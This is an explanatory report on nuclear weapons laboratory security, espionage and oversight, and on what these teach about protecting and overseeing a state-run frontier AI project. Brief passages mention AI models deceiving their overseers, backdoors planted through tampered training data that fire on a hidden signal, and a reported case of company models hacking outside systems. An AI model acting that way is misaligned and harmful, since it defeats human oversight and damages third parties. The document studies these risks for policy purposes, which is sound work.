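# Lessons from national laboratory security and oversight for state-run frontier AI

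## National laboratories, frontier AI and the idea of a state-run effort

The United States designs and builds its nuclear weapons at sites that the government owns and private organisations run. The arrangement goes back to 1943, when the Army opened a secret laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, and had the University of California manage it. Since then, spies have passed weapon secrets out of the laboratories, staff have lost track of classified data, and workers have died in accidents. Official inquiries followed most of these failures, and many of their findings are public. Congress has also reorganised oversight of the whole system.

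The national laboratories' record is relevant to proposals for state-run frontier AI. Private companies now develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time. Some politicians and analysts want a government to own or direct this work, and they tend to use the wartime atomic bomb project as their model. A state-run effort would have to stop rivals from stealing the models and support alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do.

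### Who runs a weapons laboratory

*Nuclear Security* (2023), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which checks federal agencies for Congress, lists eight sites in the weapons complex. Three are laboratories in the usual sense. The other five are mostly factories, but one is a former test range.

| Site | Where | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos National Laboratory | New Mexico | Designs nuclear explosives; makes plutonium cores |
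| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | California | Designs nuclear explosives |
| Sandia National Laboratories | New Mexico and elsewhere | Engineers the non-nuclear parts and fits them into a working weapon |
| Kansas City National Security Campus | Missouri | Makes and buys non-nuclear components |
| Y-12 National Security Complex | Tennessee | Makes uranium components; stores highly enriched uranium |
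| Pantex Plant | Texas | Assembles weapons and takes them apart |
| Savannah River Site (weapons operations) | South Carolina | Supplies tritium, a hydrogen isotope that boosts a warhead's yield |
| Nevada National Security Site | Nevada and elsewhere | Runs experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion |

The government owns the laboratories' buildings, equipment and plutonium, but the scientists work for a management and operating contractor. The contractor is a university, a company or a consortium of both that runs the laboratory under a government contract. People in the field call this the government-owned, contractor-operated model.

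Several layers of officials oversee the contractor. Each site has a federal field office, whose civil servants monitor the contractor's work, approve some of it in advance and help to assess the contractor's performance, which determines part of its fee. The field offices answer to headquarters in Washington. For the weapons sites, that is the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency within the US Department of Energy (DOE) that has run the programme since 2000. Headquarters chooses the contractors, writes the security and safety rules and allocates the money. Congress approves the funding and can change the structure by law. Its auditors at GAO can demand documents, interview staff and publish their findings, but cannot order anyone to fix the problems they find. DOE also has its own inspectors.

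In 2022, GAO counted over 13,000 federal employees at DOE and over 120,000 people working for its contractors, or about nine contract staff for every civil servant. These totals cover the whole department, which had 23 contractor-run sites in January 2023, so they include many people whose work is unrelated to weapons. GAO treats all employees and contract staff as potential insiders because the government defines an insider as anyone with authorised access to its people, buildings, information, equipment or networks, including visitors with trusted access.

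The contractor model mainly gives the government access to talent. A contractor can hire outside the civil-service pay scales and offer physicists something like the working life of a university. But much of the expertise then belongs to the contractor's employees, so federal overseers often depend on the people they oversee to explain what is going on. An AI company could fit this arrangement fairly easily. The government would own the data centre and the AI models, and the company would still employ the researchers.

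### Clearances, Restricted Data and need-to-know

Anyone who handles weapon secrets needs a security clearance, which the government grants after investigating the person's background. DOE has its own two clearances, Q and L. Q requires a deeper investigation and can give access to the most sensitive nuclear information, while L covers less sensitive material. DOE officials told GAO that "a significant percentage" of the department's employees and contractors hold the special clearances required for nuclear information and material.

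Much of what these clearances protect is Restricted Data, a category Congress created in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It now covers information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and certain enriched forms of uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because no official has to classify it. A new idea about warhead design is Restricted Data from the moment someone has it until the government declassifies it, whereas ordinary military information becomes secret when an authorized official decides that it should be.

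AI research has no equivalent. Companies protect their training methods with trade-secret law and employment contracts, but researchers move between competitors and take much of what they know with them. A government that took over a frontier effort would have to decide how much of that knowledge to classify, and what to do about people who already have it and do not want to join.

A clearance alone does not give a person access to secret information. Under the need-to-know rule, the person's task must also require it, so a metallurgist at Y-12 with a Q clearance may not read Livermore's design codes unless an assignment calls for it. Compartmentalisation extends this rule by dividing secret work so that each group knows only its own part. This limits how much one traitor can give away, but it also makes mistakes harder to catch, since the one person who would have recognised an error may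 be working in another compartment.

### What a frontier AI effort has to protect

Developers train a model by running large amounts of data through specialised chips and adjusting the model's internal numbers until its output improves. The finished numbers are called the model weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

The non-profit research organisation RAND (2024) focused its study of AI security on model weights because they are the product of all the expensive work that goes into a model. Published estimates at the time put the training cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 at $78 million and of Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million. By RAND's figures, running a stolen model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The exact numbers are out of date, but the gap between them matters because a thief pays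 only to run the model, not to train it. RAND judged that at least one of the most capable models of the time, and arguably two, had already leaked beyond recovery.

Model weights are harder to guard than plutonium in one respect, because a thief can copy them without leaving the gap in the inventory that stolen plutonium would. However, frontier weights ran to terabytes in 2024, and a security team can watch for transfers of that size or physically throttle them. Most people who use a model at work also do not need to read its weights directly, so engineers can limit them to a restricted interface.

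Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for training or running models, are harder to protect than model weights. RAND used the example of a model's architecture, the structure that developers fix before training. The architecture is far less information than the weights, many more people need it for their daily work, and it can leave the building "in the mind of an engineer". RAND concentrated on weights partly because securing them is the more tractable problem. A state-run effort would have to protect the methods too, because a rival with the methods and enough chips can train its own model.

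An intruder who can alter the training data or code might also teach a model to misbehave when it receives a hidden signal, without stealing anything. RAND's study did not cover this kind of sabotage. Its security levels, which have become a common yardstick in discussions of AI security, therefore measure protection against theft of the weights, not whether someone has tampered with them.

RAND built the scale from interviews with 32 specialists in government, the security industry and AI companies. Each level is defined by the attacker that a system at that level can probably stop.

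| Level | Attacker | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
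| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions in their standard operations | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies able to mount such operations more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | The handful of operations that such states put first |

SL3 includes insiders, but only disgruntled employees acting alone. The weapons laboratories have worried most about employees whom a foreign intelligence service has bribed, blackmailed or placed in the job. Those employees have the service's resources behind them, so they presumably belong at SL4 or SL5.

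The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a great power's best effort. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5, which involves near-total isolation of the weights, was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. The specialists also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. This repeats the argument over need-to-know, but here some of the people who would lose access are the ones checking the model for faults.

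Alignment researchers need much of what a secret laboratory limits. They need the strongest models, because weaker ones may not be capable of the behaviour that matters, such as deceiving their overseers. They also need computing power to train and test variants, and they compete for it with colleagues building the next model. They need critics who did not build the system and whose careers do not depend on it. Finally, someone must be free to report bad news to the people in charge and be heard.

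The last of these is hard even without classification. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, relayed a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Word of this eventually reached a newspaper, but a weapons laboratory employee who took a classified warning to a newspaper would be committing a crime.

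### Where government control of AI stands in December 2026

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at every cognitive task. The comm
issioners wanted multi-year contracts and priority supplies for private AI, cloud and data centre companies, rather than a laboratory like Los Alamos.

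The closest thing the executive branch has set up since is the Genesis Mission, led by DOE. The mission aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), and officials present it as a scientific platform in *The Genesis Mission* (Department of Energy, 2025). Much of the AI it brings to the department's researchers comes from outside. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD contributed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the mission's consortium, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026).

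No government is yet publicly known to train a frontier model itself. State-backed institutes have trained models, including Abu Dhabi's Falcon series and Switzerland's Apertus, but these have trailed the best models from companies. A classified project would not be publicly known, though the chips and electricity that frontier training requires would be difficult to hide for long.

The public argument in 2026 has mostly been about whether the government should own shares in AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that it own half of the large ones. On 5 June President Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, saying "It would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). By July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting a five per cent stake in each leading company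 for US sovereign funds, according to a Financial Times story cited by Moon (2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). In an interview published around the start of October, Trump was still undecided, saying "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a commentary from a free-market think tank, divides such proposals into "hard" nationalisation, or outright government ownership, and "soft" nationalisation through equity stakes or profit-sharing. It objects to both for the same reasons. The difference is large for security, because a five per cent shareholder collects dividends but does not decide who can read the weights. At the weapons laboratories, by contrast, the government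 owns the laboratory but holds no shares in the contractors.

Meanwhile, the administration has asked the companies to regulate themselves. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Basu reported that the accord provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and that Trump called it "morally binding". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as voluntary. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it and said it was only "a start". The text leaves room for later laws, and a White House task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

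Those laws now exist in draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three bills before Congress in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues add that this would in effect formalise what the administration already does, which suggests that September's self-policing was backed by a good deal of informal government permission. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would go furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. This arrangement would resemble a federal field office, but without government ownership. Most of the bill's measures would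 take 18 months to come into force.

### For and against state control

The security case for a state-run effort starts from the top of RAND's scale. If SL5 takes help from the national security community, then a company on its own probably cannot keep its weights from a great power that badly wants them, and a government can bring counterintelligence officers, cleared staff and armed guards. A single project would also have less reason to cut corners in order to beat the company across town. Some support for this comes from opponents. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, consider a US national project unacceptably dangerous and would prefer an international halt. They nonetheless credit it with a "centralized ability to implement safeguards" and with limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities, and they rate its risk of misuse as low, where the present light-touch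 approach gets a high. (The case for equity stakes is mostly a case about who shares in the profits, and it could be right or wrong without affecting any of this.)

The R Street Institute argues against a state-run project because officials would end up choosing which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop. It says this would harm innovation, competition and free speech, when taxes and general regulation could meet the same concerns. Barnett and Scher fear an arms race and the seizure of power by whoever controls the project. They judge the risk of losing control of the AI to be high under both a national project and the light-touch approach, so in their view nationalisation alone does nothing for the alignment problem. They rate the risk of misuse lower under a national project, but the risks of war and of a lasting bad regime rise from middling to high. They also want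 any project to have a safety plan under which it could "safely notice that its development strategy is too dangerous", which would be difficult for an organisation set up to win a race. The premise that governments are good at keeping secrets also needs checking, since RAND's examples of organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security include several US intelligence agencies.

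## Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, 1943–46: spies, secrecy and a hidden hazard

The Manhattan Project, the Army's wartime effort to build an atomic bomb, was the US government's first attempt to keep a whole new technology secret. Roughly 200,000 people worked on the bomb in the United States, Britain and Canada. Factories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, from ordinary uranium. Reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium, and scientists at Los Alamos designed the weapons. Germany and Japan learned little about this work, but the Soviet Union, then a US ally, learned a great deal.

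### How much each person could know

General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, enforced need-to-know strictly. Nobody could travel between sites without his permission, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, and workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors. One reason was that the project's existence was secret, so even a junior employee could have alerted Germany. Groves also thought people worked better if they kept to their own tasks. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, adds that he saw the scientists' work as only one of many critical components. Because he was also managing builders and factories, he presumably saw less need for everyone to hear what the physicists were discussing.

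J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, accepted tight control over what left the laboratory but insisted that the people inside it talk to each other. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes the rules he had settled by June 1943. Staff could read a document if it would help them work more effectively or keep secrets more easily. The laboratory did not regulate conversation, though it urged people to think before speaking. It also started a technical colloquium, which soon met every week.

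Groves complained that the colloquium involved too much discussion of the overall project. Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale, and they compromised by admitting the scientific staff but not technicians or other workers. Groves still banned discussion of production schedules, and of engineering details at Oak Ridge and the project's Chicago laboratory, even though Los Alamos badly needed this information. Morale seems a weaker argument than the one the museum attributes to Oppenheimer, that the scientists could not solve difficult problems without such exchanges. He may have believed both and used the one he thought Groves would accept.

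As a result, the laboratory was fairly open on the inside and closed to the outside. A fence nine and a half feet high, with alarms and floodlights, surrounded the technical area. Censors read personal mail from December 1943, and until late 1944 residents could leave the area only in emergencies. Security was looser inside the fence, where night patrols picked up about thirty unsecured documents a week. Feynman, a junior physicist there, recalls in *Los Alamos From Below* that anyone could pull papers out through the bottom of padlocked filing cabinets.

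After the war, Feynman opened nine cabinets containing a copy of every document in the Los Alamos library. The library had a vault and armed guards, but Frederic de Hoffmann, who was deciding which documents to declassify, had tired of going there and had copied everything for his own office. All nine cabinets had the combination 27-18-28, the first digits of the mathematical constant e.

### Five spies

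Historians now know of at least five Soviet spies who worked at Los Alamos or Oak Ridge, or on the processes used there. Klaus Fuchs did by far the most damage. He was a German physicist who had fled to Britain in 1933 and received a British clearance in 1941. By then the British government knew that Gestapo reports called him a Communist, but it had no way of checking this, according to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the atomic programme. Britain vouched for Fuchs when he came to the United States with a British team. The Americans did not ask how Britain had checked him, because it was a sovereign country.

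In New York in 1944, Fuchs helped develop gaseous diffusion, which became Oak Ridge's main method of enriching uranium. From August 1944 until June 1946 he worked in the theoretical division at Los Alamos, where he studied implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium until it detonates. He gave the Soviets detailed written data on both methods. His colleagues knew him as scrupulous about following the security rules.

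American codebreakers identified Fuchs by deciphering wartime Soviet cables in a programme called Venona. A memo from their agency, AFSA (1950), dates the identification to August 1949. History of Government's *What's the Context?* (2020) recounts that MI5, the security service, interviewed him several times before British police arrested him in February 1950. A court sentenced him to 14 years.

Fuchs described his courier, Harry Gold, to the FBI, and Gold led agents to David Greenglass in June 1950. Greenglass was an Army machinist at Los Alamos who worked on moulds for the implosion bomb's explosive charges. He had joined the Young Communist League at 16, but the Army assigned him to the laboratory anyway. He learned that he was working on an atomic bomb from his wife, who had heard it from the Soviet network that wanted to recruit him. He then supplied sketches, a written description of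 the bomb and a list of colleagues who might be willing to spy. But he had no scientific training and could not provide a formula that a Soviet official asked him for. Gold's superior later decided that a second trip to see Greenglass was not worthwhile.

Theodore Hall had graduated from Harvard at 18 and was the youngest scientist at Los Alamos. He held the security clearance that the project required of all personnel. The implosion data he gave the Soviets added to Fuchs's material and helped confirm it. The public learned of his spying only in 1995, when the US government released the Venona cables, and prosecutors never charged him.

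George Koval was a professional officer of Soviet military intelligence. He came from Iowa, moved to the Soviet Union with his parents in 1932 and returned as an agent in 1940, using his real name. When the Army drafted him in 1943, he lied about his parents and employment and left out his years abroad. No one did more than a cursory background check, according to a CIA-published review of Ann Hagedorn's biography of him (CIA, 2021).

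The Army made Koval a health physicist, someone who measures radiation to protect workers. The job gave him a top-secret clearance and let him move freely around Oak Ridge. From June 1945 he did the same work at a plant in Dayton, Ohio, that made polonium for the initiator, the part of the bomb that starts the chain reaction. A Russian military newspaper said in 2007 that the first Soviet bomb's initiator followed Koval's "recipe", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval*. He left the United States in 1948. The FBI came across him in 1954 while investigating someone else, and the public first learned he was a spy in 2007, when Vladimir Putin gave him a posthumous medal.

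The fifth spy, Oscar Seborer, stayed hidden longest. He was an Army technician who worked at Oak Ridge and then, from December 1944, at Los Alamos, in a group that developed the firing circuits for the implosion bomb's detonators. Several of his siblings were Communists, but security officers began to question his loyalty only after the war, when he worked for the Navy. He resigned in 1951, sailed for Europe and ended up in Moscow. An informant inside the American Communist Party told the FBI about his spying in 1955. By then he was out of reach, and a vigorous investigation might have exposed the informant. The case stayed in the files until Klehr and Haynes (2019) pieced it together in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*.

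Nobody has established what Seborer passed on. His contact in New York told the informant that it was "the formula for the 'A' bomb", but Soviet intelligence wrote in a 1947 message that his group "had hardly been used for work". The New York Times suggested in 2020 that he probably knew more than the other three Los Alamos spies. Carr (2020), a historian at the laboratory, rejects this in *Oscar Seborer*, pointing out that Seborer would have understood a few electronic components but very little about the rest of the bomb. Carr considers Seborer's information about as valuable as Greenglass's.

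The vetting was poor partly because the Army did it alone. The FBI was not responsible for checking the project's staff until 1947, and Groves reportedly did not trust it to. The Army also had to hire tens of thousands of people quickly, and it put much of its effort into keeping out German, Italian and Japanese agents. Groves knew he had taken some chances. In a letter about the handover to civilian control, he told the new chairman, David Lilienthal, that the FBI knew of everyone on the project who had derogatory information on file. Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog, reproduces the letter.

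### How much time the spies saved

Estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviet Union range from six months to ten years. William Laurence, a New York Times science writer, put it at no less than three years and possibly ten. The Joint Committee quoted him but settled on at least 18 months for the combined spying of Fuchs, Greenglass and two physicists from the British and Canadian programmes. Gordon Dean, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, credited Fuchs alone with saving one to two years, according to Papers Past's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, a November 1950 newspaper report. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a more recent estimate of six months to two years.

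The committee supported its figure by asking how far ahead the American programme would have been if it had known early in the war what the Soviets knew by the end of 1945. This is a strange way to measure the benefit to the Soviet Union, because the United States had uranium. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get any, as the historian David Holloway explains in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). A Soviet team then in Germany had found a hundred tons of uranium oxide. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, reportedly said this saved a year in building the first reactor. If so, that one find saved about as much time as all of Fuchs's spying did by the lower estimates. By 1951 the Soviet project involved over 600,000 people, about half of them looking for uranium or mining it.

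Former Soviet officials have quarrelled over the credit too. In the 1990s some retired intelligence officers credited the Soviet bomb to their information. The scientists were incensed and published secret records to show how much they had worked out themselves, though they admitted the intelligence had helped them avoid approaches that would have failed. Yuli Khariton, one of the most senior scientists, wrote that the whole Soviet people should be "deeply grateful" to Fuchs. Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without the spies, but more slowly.

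Espionage seems to have saved the Soviet Union about one or two years. It tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the CIA had estimated in 1946 that it would succeed sometime between 1950 and 1953. The spies could tell Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet bomb project, which route had worked, but he still needed uranium ore, which they could not supply.

### The hazard at Oak Ridge

When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. If enough uranium-235 is in one place, the reaction sustains itself, or "goes critical". The amount needed depends on the surroundings. Water slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235, so a tank of uranium solution can go critical with far less uranium than a bomb needs. An accident of this kind usually produces a burst of radiation that can kill people nearby, rather than a nuclear explosion.

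By Feynman's account, nobody at Oak Ridge knew about the effect of water. The senior staff knew that they were separating uranium isotopes but not how the bomb worked, and most of the workers did not know what the plant was for. The Army had calculated how much uranium-235 a bomb required and concluded that the plant would be safe because it would never hold that much purified material. This limit was wrong because it ignored the effect of water. The workers knew where the tanks were, but the physicists who could have spotted the mistake were in New Mexico.

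The discovery came about by chance. Oak Ridge kept making errors in measuring how much uranium-235 its samples contained, and Emilio Segrè, a physicist at Los Alamos, said he would have to go and see what the staff were doing. The Army objected that information from Los Alamos should stay there, but eventually gave way. As Segrè walked through the plant, he saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium nitrate solution. He asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way, and they said they would.

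Oppenheimer told Segrè to inspect the whole Oak Ridge plant and note where uranium would accumulate. At Los Alamos, one group calculated safe amounts of uranium in solution, and Feynman's group did the same for dry powder in boxes. Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge and found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. For example, Segrè had noticed many boxes in one room but not those on the other side of the wall, which neutrons could pass through.

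The remedies were fairly simple. The plant could add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and keep the boxes further apart. But the colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give the staff the rules without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that people could not follow such rules unless they understood them. As Oppenheimer had instructed, he added that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were told. The colonel thought about it for five minutes and agreed. Oak Ridge then set up its own groups to do the calculations, and its engineers began to redesign the plant. When Feynman returned a few months later to check the plans, he pointed at a symbol he did not recognise and asked what would happen if that valve got stuck. The engineers traced the pipes and realised he had found a real fault.

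Feynman told this story decades later, as a comic one in which he comes off well. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says only that he helped Oak Ridge's engineers calculate safe ways of storing material. That confirms the hazard and the remedy, but Segrè's argument with the Army and the scene with the colonel rest on Feynman's word. His claim that the plant "would have blown up" is also too strong, since an accident would more likely have killed a few workers through radiation exposure.

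### Two deaths at Los Alamos

Los Alamos had its own criticality accidents, and the victims understood the danger. On 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian was stacking tungsten carbide blocks by hand around a 6.2-kilogram ball of plutonium. The blocks reflected neutrons back into the metal, and he was measuring how close it came to going critical. One block slipped, and he died of radiation sickness within a month. On 21 May 1946, Louis Slotin was showing his replacement a similar experiment that used two beryllium half-shells as the reflector, and he was keeping them apart with a screwdriver. The screwdriver slipped, the shells closed, and the people in the room saw a blue flash. Slotin knocked the shells apart with his hands but died nine days later.

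Both deaths came after Japan had announced its surrender, so wartime urgency is a poor excuse for them, especially Slotin's. Los Alamos had also had earlier warning of the danger. Slides from the laboratory on the American Nuclear Society's website describe previous experiments in which a larger burst than expected exposed staff to radiation. Daghlian, Slotin and Fuchs had all taken part in that work.

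After Slotin's death, the laboratory stopped doing such experiments by hand and had operators control the equipment from a distance, according to APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2014). The change worked for the experiments it covered. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970* (1971) lists another accident at Los Alamos in April 1952, which it attributes to a computation error. It produced about five times as many fissions as Slotin's, but killed no one. (Criticality safety in the laboratory's other work was still causing trouble in this century.)

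Oak Ridge's workers were in danger because no one had told them about the hazard. Openness would not have protected Daghlian and Slotin, because their safety depended on keeping their hands steady.

### Whether openness did more harm than good

Fuchs is the best argument against Oppenheimer's policy. Carr notes that Fuchs, as a member of the scientific staff, could attend meetings that cut across divisions and knew something about the work of every major part of the laboratory. Stricter compartments would have kept some of this from him, but probably not the most valuable parts, which he needed to know for his own work. He had helped to design the gaseous diffusion plant, and it was his job to study implosion.

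The other cases are even harder to blame on the colloquium. Koval spied at two sites that followed Groves's rules. Greenglass, a technician, could not attend, and Seborer almost certainly could not either. Hall is the only other spy a stricter policy inside Los Alamos might have hindered.

Compartmentalisation did limit the damage. The Joint Committee thought that only a few hundred of the 200,000 people involved could have given the Soviets sweeping information, and Greenglass soon had nothing useful left to tell them. Groves's system seems to have worked reasonably well against technicians with narrow jobs, but it failed against a leading theorist and a safety inspector whose job took him everywhere.

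It is harder to show that openness made the bomb possible, because nobody tried building one without it. Oak Ridge and Hanford solved very difficult engineering problems under Groves's rules. The best evidence for openness comes from a group that Feynman led at Los Alamos, made up of young Army technicians who ran calculating machines. They had completed three problems in nine months without being told what the numbers were for. Oppenheimer then got special permission for Feynman to explain the project to them. They began working nights and inventing better methods, and completed nine problems in the next three months.

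The explanation was only part of the reason for this ninefold improvement, though Feynman gives it all the credit. The group had also just replaced a supervisor who had become distracted by the machines, and it had started running several problems at once. Still, some of the new methods came from the technicians, who could hardly have improved a calculation they did not understand. They belonged to the Special Engineer Detachment, an Army unit for soldiers with technical skills, as did the spies Greenglass, Koval and Seborer. The same kind of briefing could also have made a spy in the unit more useful to Moscow.

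The project faced a similar trade-off with foreign scientists. The Joint Committee reported that American scientists almost unanimously thought the project could not have finished in time without their British and Canadian colleagues. The British team included Fuchs and Otto Frisch, who led the group studying critical assemblies at Los Alamos. The Americans could have accepted the team and still asked what checks Britain had made. Better vetting might not have caught Fuchs, but it would have harmed the project much less than doing without the British.

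On balance, Oppenheimer was right that people needed to know more than Groves wanted to tell them, but most of the clear benefits came from fairly limited disclosures. Oak Ridge's engineers needed to understand neutrons, and the technicians needed to know what they were calculating, but neither group needed the full design of the bomb.

A state-run AI project would have spies like Fuchs and Koval. Compartments would do little to stop leading researchers from passing on algorithmic secrets they had invented themselves. Alignment researchers, like health physicists, would need access to much of the project to find its hazards, which would make their jobs attractive to a foreign intelligence service. Vetting them with particular care would make more sense than cutting their access until they could no longer do the work. A rival that stole the project's methods would still have to find chips,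 much as the Soviet Union had to find uranium. But stolen model weights would be more like a finished bomb, which no spy at Los Alamos could have smuggled out.

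## The Wen Ho Lee case and the 1999 reorganisation

The wartime spies at Los Alamos gave away secrets for years before anyone noticed. In the 1990s, by contrast, the government had evidence that China had learned something about American warheads, and it spent years investigating Wen Ho Lee, whom it never charged with spying. During the investigation, Lee copied weapon design codes onto a portable tape without anyone noticing.

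Wen Ho Lee was a Taiwan-born scientist who worked on computer codes in X Division, the part of Los Alamos that designs nuclear weapons. The fullest account of the investigation is the Attorney General's Review Team's *Final Report on the Handling of the Los Alamos National Laboratory Investigation* (2000), usually called the Bellows report after Randy Bellows, the federal prosecutor who led the review. His team conducted about 170 interviews and obtained some 42,000 pages of documents. The government deleted many passages before releasing the report, including most of the detail about what China knew.

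### What China seemed to know

In 1995 a US intelligence agency obtained a classified Chinese report, later known as the "walk-in" document. It described technical features of seven American thermonuclear warheads, including the W-88, a compact warhead carried on the Navy's Trident submarine missiles. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999), a group of outside advisers, thought serious questions remained about when and why the document was written and why it was given to the United States. The board also pointed out that the information in it had been widely available for more than a decade at the weapons laboratories, the Defense Department and private contractors.

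DOE asked a group of weapon designers and intelligence analysts what the document meant. In September 1995, after arguing over individual words, they agreed on nine short points. According to *The Predicate*, a chapter of the Bellows report, they concluded that China had obtained some classified information and that this had helped it avoid unproductive approaches. But they also thought China might have made its advances on its own.

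DOE's intelligence office sent the nine points to the CIA but not to the FBI. In October it briefed the FBI without the document or any of the weapon designers, and it described a larger loss than the experts had found. This greatly narrowed the range of suspects, because a few facts about the W-88 could have come from many documents at many sites, while a substantial part of the design pointed to the small number of people who had worked on it closely. The FBI therefore spent years "investigating the wrong crime". A CIA assessment in September 1997 should have alerted the FBI to the mistake, but the FBI discovered it only in 1999.

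By then the affair had become political. In May 1999 a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox published a declassified report concluding that China had stolen design information on all seven warheads. The intelligence agencies had been more cautious in April. They thought espionage had probably sped up China's work, but they could not separate its contribution from those of published research and China's own efforts. The advisory board sided with the agencies, rejecting both the claim that China had learned very little and the claim that China had nearly duplicated the W-88.

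### How one couple became the suspects

DOE ran its own inquiry between September 1995 and May 1996 with one investigator, whom an FBI agent helped for a few weeks. They reviewed records at Los Alamos and Livermore but interviewed only three people, because they were afraid of alerting the spy. According to *The Department of Energy's Administrative Inquiry*, another chapter of the Bellows report, they therefore avoided the scientists who could have told them how widely the design information had spread. They never visited Pantex, although they had planned to, and they did not review Sandia's staff. They eliminated Livermore because a scientist there had misunderstood their question.

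In March 1996 the FBI agent wrote a plan for the full investigation he expected to follow, with further checks at Livermore, Sandia, Pantex and three other places. The DOE investigator's signed report, marked "pending", kept a warning that the team still had to review records at several locations. The version DOE sent to the FBI in May was marked "closed". It left out the plan and the warning, and dropped a third suspect without giving a good reason. It said that Lee and his wife, Sylvia, "appear the most logical suspects". The FBI agent's name was on this report, but he had never seen it. An FBI manager who read it later called it "a piece of junk" and thought there could easily be three hundred suspects.

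Lee was a reasonable person to investigate. He had travelled to China twice and met nuclear scientists there. In 1982 he had telephoned a former Livermore employee whom the FBI suspected of passing secrets to China, and he had then denied making the call. The FBI looked into this and closed the case in 1984, but it did not formally tell DOE what it had learned, information that might have led DOE to revoke Lee's clearance. In 1996, two days after receiving DOE's report, the FBI opened a full investigation of the Lees, but it made the mistake of investigating nobody else.

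The FBI then neglected the one investigation it had. For much of the time, it was the lowest priority in the Albuquerque office's foreign intelligence programme. Headquarters sent two extra agents to work on it, but Albuquerque gave them other jobs. In August 1997 Justice Department lawyers refused to apply for a surveillance order under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets a special court authorise the monitoring of suspected foreign agents. The Attorney General's Review Team concluded that the lawyers were wrong to refuse, because the evidence in the draft application met the legal standard. But it also found that the draft repeated DOE's misstatements, so nobody who knew the truth could have submitted it to a court.

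### The computer nobody searched

From at least 1993, Lee had been moving files from the laboratory's secure computer network to its open one. They included source codes, which simulate nuclear explosions, and "input decks", which give the materials and geometry of particular weapons. He put the files into 19 archives on the open network, where anyone with his user number and password could download them over the internet. They stayed there until January 1999. In 1993 and 1994 he copied 17 of the archives onto nine portable tapes. In 1997, during the FBI investigation, he made a tenth tape, which included the latest version of a major weapon design code.

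The FBI director's *Statement for the Record* put the total at the equivalent of 400,000 pages and said that the downloading took nearly 40 hours over 70 days. Lee had to override controls meant to prevent accidental transfers, and he removed classification markings. DOE had known that such transfers were possible. The advisory board found a 1986 inspection report warning that a user at one weapons laboratory could declassify a file undetected and move it to the open part of the system.

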